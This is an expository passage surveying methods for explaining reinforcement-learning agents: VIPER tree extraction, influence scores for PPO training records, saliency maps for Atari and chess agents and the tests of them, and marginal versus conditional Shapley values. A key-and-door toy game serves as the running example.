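A decision tree is a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a cutoff, that ends in an action. *Verifiable reinforcement learning via policy extraction* (Solar Lezama, Pu and Bastani, 2018) combined DAgger's approach with trees in an algorithm called VIPER. DAgger uses only the action the original chose, while VIPER also uses an estimate of how much a wrong choice could worsen the result.

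*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the algorithm to games with several agents, sets out the steps. In each round the latest tree plays the game, the original supplies the right action for every state the tree reached, and these examples join the earlier ones. VIPER then draws a training set from the whole collection, picking each state in proportion to the weight

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

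and fits a new tree to it. The weight is the difference between the return expected from the original's play and the return expected after the worst available action. At the door in the key-and-door game, it is 8 with the key and 2 without it.

The weights matter most when a tree is too small to get every action right. Suppose a tree has room for only one action at the door, and the collection contains three visits without the key for every visit with it. Walking round gives the fewest disagreements, because it is wrong in only one visit out of four. But that one error has a weight of 8, while the three errors from opening the door have a total weight of $3 \times 2 = 6$, so VIPER chooses to open the door.

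The formula uses the worst move, which may not be the one the tree mistakenly makes. A position with one disastrous move and several equally good ones gets a high weight even if the tree only confuses the good ones. A position where every move is equally good gets a weight of zero, so the tree can differ from the original there without penalty. This is sensible if the goal is a tree that plays well, but a drawback if the goal is to learn what the original does, because a tree can match the original's score without making the same moves.

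When a learning algorithm produces a policy but no $Q$ estimates, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* uses the logarithm of the original policy's action probability, $\log \pi^*(s,a)$, instead. The weight then depends on how low a probability the original policy gives its least likely action. If that probability is unjustifiably low, the weight will exaggerate how much the choice of action matters. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to VIPER, because the guarantee requires a convex loss (one without misleading local minima), and the loss for decision trees is not convex.

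Even so, the trees that Solar Lezama and colleagues extracted performed as well as the original network in a variant of Atari Pong, a toy game based on Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers also proved that the tree for the Atari variant was robust and that the tree for the toy game never loses.

The Pong tree received a symbolic description of the state instead of the screen image, so its tests could refer to meaningful quantities. The result therefore doesn't show that a tree could replace a network that plays from pixels. The proofs also apply only to the trees, so they help someone who lets the tree play but not someone who keeps using the network.

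Trees can also be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because it can grow trees with many nodes. A person can't work through a deep tree unaided, even though a computer can always list the tests that led to an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAgger's but still didn't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Shrinking a tree makes it easier to follow but usually raises its error rate, and even a small increase can matter in a long game.

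### Which experience taught the agent this move?

Another way to explain a decision is to find the training examples that produced it. For a model with a fixed training set, an example's influence can be defined, at least in principle, as how much the results change when the model is retrained without it. Cheng and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate this change without retraining, and a form of Shapley value in which the training examples are the players.

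An online learner is an agent that collects its own data as it learns. If a researcher removes one experience, the agent learns something slightly different, plays differently and collects different data from then on, so the rest of the training set changes too.

Suppose a learner in the key-and-door game takes the coin almost every time. In one lucky play it fetches the key and opens the door, so it begins to fetch the key more often. A thousand similar plays follow. Without the lucky play, the learner might have gone on taking the coin, and the other thousand plays might never have happened. But if a researcher removes only the lucky play from the finished record, it will seem unimportant, because the other thousand remain and the trained agent will hardly change.

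Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, explain why existing methods can't trace how one experience affects later ones through the agent's updates. Retraining the agent without each experience in turn takes too much computation. Some faster methods assume a fixed dataset. Others follow the model through its successive updates but leave out how each update changes the data collected later. That effect is hard to differentiate because the agent samples its actions at random. Hu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors may grow exponentially from one round of training to the next.

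They therefore narrow the question to a single round of training in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy and stores the results in a buffer, and the algorithm then updates the network from that buffer. Because the buffer doesn't change during the updates, they can ask which of its records pushed the network towards a given behaviour.

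Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and some estimates, including the advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Hu and colleagues score record $z_i$ by

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, z_i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i)$$

$\theta_j$ is the network's parameters at update $j$, $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch of records used in that update, $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective that training maximizes, and $f$ is the quantity to explain. The two gradients are the directions in which moving the parameters raises $f$ and $\mathcal{L}$. The score is positive when they point the same way, because learning from the record then also raises $f$, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

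To explain one action, they set $f$ to $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. To explain progress in general, they would ideally use the expected return, but that changes with the policy and is noisy to measure. No fixed set of test examples exists, as it would for a classifier. Their substitute uses the states and actions from the start of the round:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

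where $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\hat{A}^{\text{ref}}$ is the estimated advantage. This quantity rises when the network makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, from small grid worlds to simulated driving and walking. The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a grid game, they checked the estimates against repeated roll-outs from the same state and action. Many of the harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign, so training encouraged poor actions or discouraged good ones.

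In the driving task, an agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records linked slowing down with a good estimate, or another action with a bad one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the influential records came from situations similar to the one being explained. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and mainly noise. An explanation from a late round could therefore miss the experiences that formed the habit.

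The method is awkwardly circular, because the estimates that define progress can themselves be wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that individual errors matter less once they combine many records. Their best evidence is that performance consistently improved when they removed the records with negative scores from one round and trained again from the same starting network. This supports the scores for groups of records, though not necessarily the score of any one record.

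Hu and colleagues then filtered the records in every round. Agents trained this way needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training, while agents trained with random filtering did worse than ordinary training. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since Hu and colleagues tried several filtering levels and reported the best, with three random seeds per task. Removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice, probably because the influences of separate records do not simply add up. They also used the method when training a language model to produce less toxic text, and cut the running time to about a quarter.

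In the key-and-door example, the method could show that the lucky play raised the probability of fetching the key during its own round, but it couldn't credit that play with the thousand plays that followed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the agent's policy and its data affect each other.

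## What do saliency maps of game-playing agents show?

A saliency map of a game screen shows how much an agent's output changes when each part of the screen changes. These maps are a popular way to explain a single move. Methods for making them differ in how they alter the screen and which output they measure. Many agents have two outputs worth explaining. In an actor-critic agent, for example, the actor produces the action probabilities and the critic estimates the value of the position.

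### From derivatives to blurred patches

The simplest saliency maps of agents are gradient maps like those Simonyan and colleagues made for photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found them hard to interpret. The gradient picks out the tiny change in pixels that would alter the output most, and that change often doesn't resemble anything that could appear in the game.

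They chose a change with a clearer meaning, which is to blur a small patch of the screen. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. The altered version of screen $I_t$ around pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole screen and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is largest at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 away from it, so the blur affects only the area around that pixel. The network then processes both versions, and the patch's score is half the squared change in its output:

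$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores that the network converts into probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of screens so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest screen blurred. Repeating the calculation at every fifth pixel gives one map for the policy and another for the value estimate. Squaring removes the sign, so a bright patch may have counted for the chosen move or against it.

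In Pong, the agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues often won with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While the agent set up this shot, the saliency map highlighted its paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was using a fixed series of moves to exploit the game's determinism. This fits the later finding by Danesh and colleagues that a Pong policy could do without observations altogether.

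However, the map alone allows another reading. The blur left earlier screens intact, so the agent's recurrent memory could still have held the ball's position. When Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector by 1 per cent, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

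They also ran a test with a known answer. They added pixels to the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate that agent. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. Nobody could distinguish the two kinds of agent by watching them play, but their maps clearly differed in all three games. The method can therefore detect that an agent relies on a planted cue. This is easier than working out a strategy, because it only requires finding where the information is, not how the agent uses it.

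### SARFA and the bishop on b6

Rahul Iyer and colleagues proposed masking whole objects instead of patches. Their method finds each object by matching it to a stored picture, covers it with the background colour, and measures how much the $Q$ estimate for the chosen action $\hat a$ falls:

$$S = Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the screen without the object.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show how both methods can highlight pieces that have nothing to do with the move. The chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves its bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move worse, so object masking highlights it. Removing Black's pawn on c6 improves a different move, bishop to b4,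 without changing the value of bishop to b6. This changes the policy as a whole, so the squared-change formula highlights the pawn.

Their method, SARFA (short for "specific and relevant feature attribution"), looks for pieces that affect the chosen move but have little effect on how the other moves compare with one another. It first turns the $Q$ estimates into relative preferences and measures how far the preference for the chosen move falls when a piece is missing:

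$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

It then leaves out the chosen move, computes the preferences among the remaining moves, and compares them with and without the piece:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\Vert\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\bigr)}$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is 0 if the two sets of preferences are identical and grows as they differ, so $K$ falls from 1 towards 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is low if either of them is low:

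$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The white queen gets a low score because removing it hardly changes the preference for the bishop move. $K$ lowers the black pawn's score. The knight gets a high score because removing it mainly weakens the bishop move.

On the first screen of the key-and-door game, the agent's $Q$ estimates are 10 for the key and 3 for the coin. Suppose covering a patch of background lowers both estimates by 3. Object masking gives the patch a score of 3, while SARFA gives it 0 because the agent's preference for the key hasn't changed. If covering the key lowers the key's estimate to 3 and leaves the coin's unchanged, the preference falls from 0.999 to 0.5, and SARFA gives the key a score of 0.67.

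With only two actions, as in this example, there is just one remaining action, so $K$ is always 1 and has no influence on the score. Dividing every reward in the game by 100 would leave the agent's choices the same but lower the key's score to about 0.03, because the exponentials depend on the size of the $Q$ values. SARFA scores from games with different reward scales are therefore hard to compare.

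Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces they thought mattered, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. SARFA's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, so an important piece scored higher than an unimportant one in 92 per cent of pairs. SARFA did better than the two earlier methods, and removing a random unimportant piece from each position left its figure at 0.92. In a separate study, 40 players solved 72 per cent of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57 per cent without a map, 41 per cent with the blur method's maps and 25 per cent with object masking.

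These results are good evidence that the maps can show people what matters in a position, but weaker evidence that they show why the program chose its move. In a puzzle with one correct move, strong players and Stockfish probably depend on much the same pieces. If a program chose a move for a bad reason, a map that accurately showed that reason would score badly on this test because it would differ from the experts' judgments.

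In another of their examples, Stockfish gives up its queen by taking a pawn on h7, and the map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. Puri and colleagues explain that the black king must take the queen, and the rook then gives checkmate on h5 while the bishop guards the king's escape square. The map doesn't show this sequence, so the reader has to supply it, even though Stockfish found the move by searching through lines of play. SARFA only removes pieces, so it also can't highlight an empty square, even though an open file may be the point of a move.

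### What researchers concluded from the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps of agents. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of the 90 papers they examined. All 46 were based on reading the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 had additional experimental evidence.

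Some claims were so vague that Atrey and colleagues couldn't see how anyone might test them. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. A better example comes from Ms. Pac-Man, where maps suggested that an agent had memorised positions. The researchers who made this claim tested it by placing an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent ignored it and carried on with its usual moves.

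To test more claims in this way, Atrey and colleagues distinguish three types of intervention:

| Intervention | What it changes | In the key-and-door game |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels, but not the state of the game | Blur the key on the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | The state, but not the concept under test | Swap the positions of the key and the coin |
| Fat-hand | The state, including relevant things that should have stayed fixed | Move the agent straight to the door, so that it also lacks the key |

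Saliency methods mostly distort the image, which can produce images unlike any the network was trained on. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the game's state directly and then draws the new screen by the game's normal rules. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the altered states.

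### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Opening a tunnel through the wall helps the player score, because the ball can then bounce around above the wall and hit many bricks. People often claim that trained agents learn to aim at tunnels, and in the frame that Atrey and colleagues started with, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map.

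They reflected the brick pattern from left to right, and in another version they also reflected the ball and paddle. An agent that aimed at tunnels anywhere on the screen should have produced a similar bright area at the new tunnel, but the bright area didn't follow the tunnel in either version. They also slid the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the symmetry. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the tunnel's presence alone could not explain the original map.

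This is strong evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but an agent that nearly always opens its tunnels on one side may have learned to aim only at tunnels there. The test also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it undermines the inference from the saliency map but doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player travels along passages and avoids enemies. On the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to guide its route, since in a deterministic game a given score tends to occur at the same place each time.

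Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's total reward fell by varying amounts, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the brightness of the score in the saliency map changed over time in almost the same way as before. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. They describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but according to the values in their appendix, three of the four are significant. Their conclusion still holds, because even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

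The saliency map correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing the score affected play. But it couldn't show how the agent used the score. The score's brightness on the map was nearly the same whether a change was harmless or damaging.

Enemies also seemed brighter when they were close to the player, but probably mostly because of something else that varied with distance in ordinary play, rather than because the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. With the blur method, the correlation between distance and brightness in 1,000 frames of ordinary play ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so nearer enemies were slightly brighter. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, only one enemy kept a significant correlation, of −0.13. With object masking, none of the correlations was significant after they moved the enemies.

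### Why a series of maps looks like a plan

Each map compares the agent's outputs for the original and altered screens at one moment. The method never lets the game continue from the altered screen, so it can't show how the change would have affected later moves. Words such as "aiming" and "digging" describe a connection between one move and later ones. A video of 1,000 maps contains 1,000 separate comparisons, so viewers have to infer that connection themselves.

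In Breakout, the agent's own play makes several changes happen together. By the time a tunnel is open, the score is high, many bricks are gone, and the tunnel is usually where the agent tends to make one. Any part of the saliency map that brightens late in the game will therefore brighten around the time a tunnel opens, which makes it tempting to attribute the brightening to the tunnel.

Greydanus and colleagues had observed such a pattern in their Breakout agent. Its value map was fairly dark, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". But a bright area on the value map shows only that the predicted return depended on that part of the wall. This would also happen if the agent had opened the tunnel by habit and the critic had learned that tunnels precede high rewards.

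To test the stronger explanation, a researcher would have to change the wall in the game state, let the agent play on, and see where it sends the ball.

### From a map to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues don't recommend abandoning saliency maps. They recommend using them to find hypotheses, and suggest writing each one in a fixed form:

> {Concepts} are salient, therefore the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

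For Breakout, this becomes "bricks are salient, therefore the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it". The last part is the most useful because researchers can use it to predict what the agent will do when they move the tunnel.

Saliency maps have led to discoveries in this way. Greydanus and colleagues noticed in the maps that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents didn't seem to track the ghosts. They then checked the game's rewards, which didn't depend on the maps, and found that being caught gave a reward of zero, with no penalty. The agents therefore had no direct signal that being caught was bad.

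### Do the maps match the network?

Researchers can also test saliency maps by computer, without asking whether people find them convincing. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five saliency-map methods on 1,000 states from each of four games.

They first replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change a lot. The blur maps changed relatively little when the output layer became random, even though this layer turns the network's internal features into action scores. Measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of the squared change over all actions, largely fixed the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that the blur formula isn't specific enough to the move.

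Their second test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the brightest pixels on the map. If the map is right, the output for the agent's original action should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues covered the screen with either black or random noise. For the advantage of the chosen action, the average areas for SARFA and for completely random maps were:

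| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA's maps beat the random maps in all four games when the test used black and lost to them in all four when it used noise. SARFA made these maps by covering parts of the screen in black, so they measured sensitivity to black patches and did well when the test also used black. When SARFA used blurring instead, its result on the noise test rose to 1.12 in Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite, but its results on the black test fell to about the level of random maps. A good score on such a test may therefore depend as much on whether the map and the test cover the screen in similar ways as on the agent. The results also varied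 widely from state to state, particularly in Breakout.

No method did well on every measure. SARFA was generally best at finding what affected the choice between actions, while covering patches with a single colour was best at finding what affected the estimated value of the position. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, although the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indication of how well the game is going, so it can affect the agent's estimate of the position's value without affecting its choice of action. Someone who mistakes a map of the estimate for a map of the choice may wrongly conclude that the agent uses the score to choose its moves.

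Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested saliency maps by trying to predict the agent's move from them. Each part of the screen counts as a vote for the action it supports most, and the agreement score is the share of states in which the winning action is the one the agent took. They noticed that food far from Pac-Man could get a very high saliency score even though the agent would need many steps to reach it. One version of their method counts only votes from parts within a chosen distance. Saliency methods that alter the input had higher agreement scores than gradient methods.

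Agreement gives researchers a number instead of an impression, but the distance rule comes from their own knowledge of the game. The rule would also work poorly in a game where the agent moves towards something far away, because it would discard that target.

### Tests since 2025

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the criticism by Atrey and colleagues. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or the paddle, and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They repeat this throughout training and compare agents trained under different conditions. They also check the main results with other saliency methods and test whether differences in saliency between agents match differences in behaviour.

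As an agent learns, it reaches different states, so its saliency maps in videos of play could change merely because the screens have changed. Using the same 50 inputs every time avoids this, because any change in the maps must then come from the network. But a fixed set may leave out positions that the agent reaches only after it has become good.

Their experiments covered Atari games, custom versions of Pong, and simulated people whose muscles the agent controls. They report that different learning algorithms produced different saliency patterns, and that the method exposed unintended strategies and overreliance on redundant senses. They tie these patterns to measurable differences in behaviour, but agree with the main point of the earlier criticism, that the profiles alone can't establish that a policy uses the highlighted features.

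Nobody knows the true reasons inside a trained network, so researchers still have nothing to check its attributions against. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) made such a check possible for the game machine instead. They rewrote the Atari 2600 so that researchers can compute derivatives through it, and their two versions exactly reproduced a standard emulator's memory and screen in all 64 games they tested. They know how every part of the machine works, so they can tell whether an attribution for it is true.

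In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon. But the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, because the machine stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which has no useful derivative. A gradient map would therefore wrongly show the joystick as having no effect. When Maier and colleagues used a smooth approximation for this one step, the whole effect correctly appeared at the cannon's edges.

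They haven't yet ranked saliency methods or studied a trained agent, so their work neither confirms nor overturns the earlier results on policies. But it provides a derivative of the next screen with respect to the move, which saliency maps of the agent's network alone leave out.

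## What happens to feature attributions when the agent's own play makes features depend on each other?

In the key-and-door game, the agent's own play makes two of its input features depend on each other: its position and whether it has the key. The agent reaches the door only when it has the key, although the rules would let it arrive without it. The Shapley values of these features therefore depend heavily on the rule that defines the network's output when only one of them is given.

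Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car that shows how much difference the rule can make. If the car would choose at random without the direction on the sign, the direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 for the right turn and the distance gets 0. If either piece of information alone would make it turn right, each gets 0.25. In both cases, the car behaves the same way when it can see the whole sign.

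To estimate what an agent would do with partial information, most methods keep the trained network as it is, fill in the unknown features with values from recorded states, and average the outputs. Retraining the agent on fewer features instead would produce a new agent that has solved a different problem. Putting an "unknown" marker in the input also works poorly, because the network wasn't trained on inputs that contain it.

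### Two ways to fill in an unknown feature

Let $f$ be the output to explain, $s$ the state to explain, $C$ the set of known features and $\bar C$ the set of unknown ones. Let $S$ be a state drawn at random from the agent's play. The marginal characteristic function draws the unknown features independently of the known ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

The conditional characteristic function draws them only from states that match the known features:

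$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Suppose we know only that the agent is at the door. The marginal function fixes the position at the door and takes the key's status from any recorded state, including states at the start. The conditional function takes the key's status only from states recorded at the door, and in all of those the agent has the key.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, call the two approaches "off-manifold" and "on-manifold". The data manifold is roughly the set of inputs that can occur, and marginal draws often fall outside it. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional function for agents. They prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, this function gives the one whose action probabilities have the lowest mean squared error from the original policy's over the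 states the agent visits.

### The door, worked both ways

The agent spends half its steps at the start without the key and half at the door with it. The output to explain is the probability that the agent opens the door when it is there with the key, which is 1. At the start without the key, this probability is 0.

The agent never meets the other two combinations, but its network would still produce an output for them. Let $u$ be the probability of opening at the door without the key, and $w$ the probability of opening at the start with the key. The probability $u$ describes something the agent might do, because it would reach that state by taking the coin. The state for $w$ cannot occur under the rules, because the agent moves to the door as soon as it takes the key.

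| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| Position | $(1+u)/2$ | $1$ |
| Key | $(1+w)/2$ | $1$ |
| Both | $1$ | $1$ |

With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. The marginal values are

$$\phi_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\tfrac{1+u}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[1 - \tfrac{1+w}{2}\Bigr] = 0.25 + 0.25(u - w)$$

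$$\phi_{\text{key}} = 0.25 + 0.25(w - u)$$

The conditional values are 0.25 for the position and 0.25 for the key, whatever $u$ and $w$ are.

The agent in this game walks round the door if it has no key, so $u = 0$. If $w$ is also 0, the marginal method gives 0.25 to each feature. If $w$ is 1, it gives 0 to the position and 0.5 to the key, even though the two networks play identically in every legal state. Training doesn't determine $w$ because the agent never encounters the state where the network would output it, so its value is a by-product of what the network learned from other states.

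The marginal values also depend only on the difference between $u$ and $w$. A network that opens the door even without the key, with $u = 1$ and $w = 1$, gets 0.25 for each feature. So does a network with $u = 0$ and $w = 0$, although the two would play differently after taking the coin. The conditional values don't distinguish them either. A researcher who wants to know $u$ would do better to put the agent at the door without the key and see what it does.

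When both features are unknown, the marginal function must draw them together from one recorded state. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses an equivalent example to show the effect of drawing them separately. If $u = w = 0$, separate draws make all four combinations of position and key equally likely, so the average probability of opening falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the total credit to divide rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

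### Credit for a feature the network never uses

Now suppose the network opens whenever the agent is at the door and never elsewhere, so $u = 1$ and $w = 0$. It ignores the key. The marginal method gives 0.5 to the position and 0 to the key, which seems right. The conditional method still gives 0.25 to each, because in the agent's play the key is a reliable sign of being at the door.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example with abstract features to argue for the marginal method. Their reasoning is causal. Inside a computer program, the inputs cause the output, however the corresponding things are related in the outside world. To measure the effect of some inputs, one should set them to chosen values and leave the others distributed as they ordinarily are. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed a formal theory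 of causation, the result of such an intervention is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_C = x_C)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output. The right-hand side is the marginal function. Observing that the agent has the key, by contrast, also provides information about where it is, so the conditional function credits the key with some of the position's effect.

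The researchers who introduced SHAP proposed the conditional function but approximated it with the marginal one because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right choice, and that attempts to improve on the approximation make the explanations worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, using data on 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the measurements, but the conditional method gave credit to all ten. In a linear example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), an unused feature gets as much conditional credit as one the model uses. Such credit could mislead someone checking whether a model ignores, say, an applicant's sex.

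The conditional method also has trouble when exact matches are rare. If no other record shares any feature value with the input being explained, knowing any one feature identifies the whole input, and all the features get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. They tried counting near matches as matches, but the attributions then depended on how near a match had to be. Attributions for an agent whose input includes precise speeds and positions would have the same problem, since exactly the same number may never occur twice.

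*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a method that also uses interventions but includes the causal relations between features. It separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. For a game-playing agent, some causal relations between features depend on its own earlier moves, so applying the method would require a causal model of the game as well as the network. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) compares the causal and marginal approaches for a robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning.

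### What a network does outside its data

The argument for the conditional method is that a trained network may behave erratically on inputs unlike any it has learned from, and marginal draws create such inputs by joining parts of different records. Saliency methods that cover or blur patches of the screen can create them too.

Frye and colleagues tested the two methods on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In an ordinary record, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In 1% of records, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, so in a correct explanation of an outlier, those five features should have the largest Shapley values.

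The marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal explanations failed because they mix records, and joining part of a record near 0 to part of a record near 1 creates a new outlier. The detector correctly flagged these artificial records, and the explanations then spread the credit over the wrong features. The test somewhat favours the conditional method, because it defines an outlier as a record that breaks the usual relations between features.

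In their other experiment, a network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. The conditional values stayed similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a bias that remains in the predictions.

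This is the reverse of the worry about unused features, and both are reasonable. A network that no longer responds to the column for sex can still make much the same predictions from other columns related to it. The marginal method is better for testing whether the program responds to the column, provided the program gives sensible outputs for unnatural inputs, while the conditional method is better for testing whether the information in the column is associated with different predictions.

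For an agent, the same distinction is between how the network responds to its inputs and what tends to occur together in play. A researcher could compute exact conditional values from a complete record of the agent's states and action probabilities, without running the network on any new input. The researcher would learn from these values that having the key goes along with opening the door, but not whether the network responds to the key. The marginal method tests the network's response, but in the key-and-door game it does so partly on a state that can never occur.

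### The same move after a change of policy

The conditional function depends on the agent's state distribution, so a change at one point in the game can alter the explanation of an unchanged decision elsewhere. Suppose the agent still opens the door with the key and walks round without it, but now sometimes takes the coin at the start. With $u = w = 0$, the Shapley values for opening at the door with the key are:

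| How often it fetches the key | Conditional: position, key | Marginal: position, key |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 9 plays in 10 | 0.225, 0.325 | 0.25, 0.30 |
| Half of all plays | 0.125, 0.625 | 0.25, 0.50 |

The agent follows the same rule at the door in every row. The key gets more credit because the agent now sometimes stands at the door without the key, so position alone no longer determines what the agent will do. The marginal values change too, since they also average over the agent's states, but the position's share stays at 0.25 in this example.

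A little randomness in the agent's moves makes it visit more states, which can reveal a difference that its usual play hides. For example, when the agent takes the coin in half of its plays, the conditional values depend on $u$. They are 0.125 and 0.625 if it walks round without the key, and 0.25 each if it opens regardless, even though the key is then unused. However, these values explain the more random policy.

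The states must also come from the policy being explained. For example, an agent might take the coin half the time early in training but later always fetch the key. Explaining its later policy with the early records would give attributions of 0.125 and 0.625 instead of 0.25 and 0.25.

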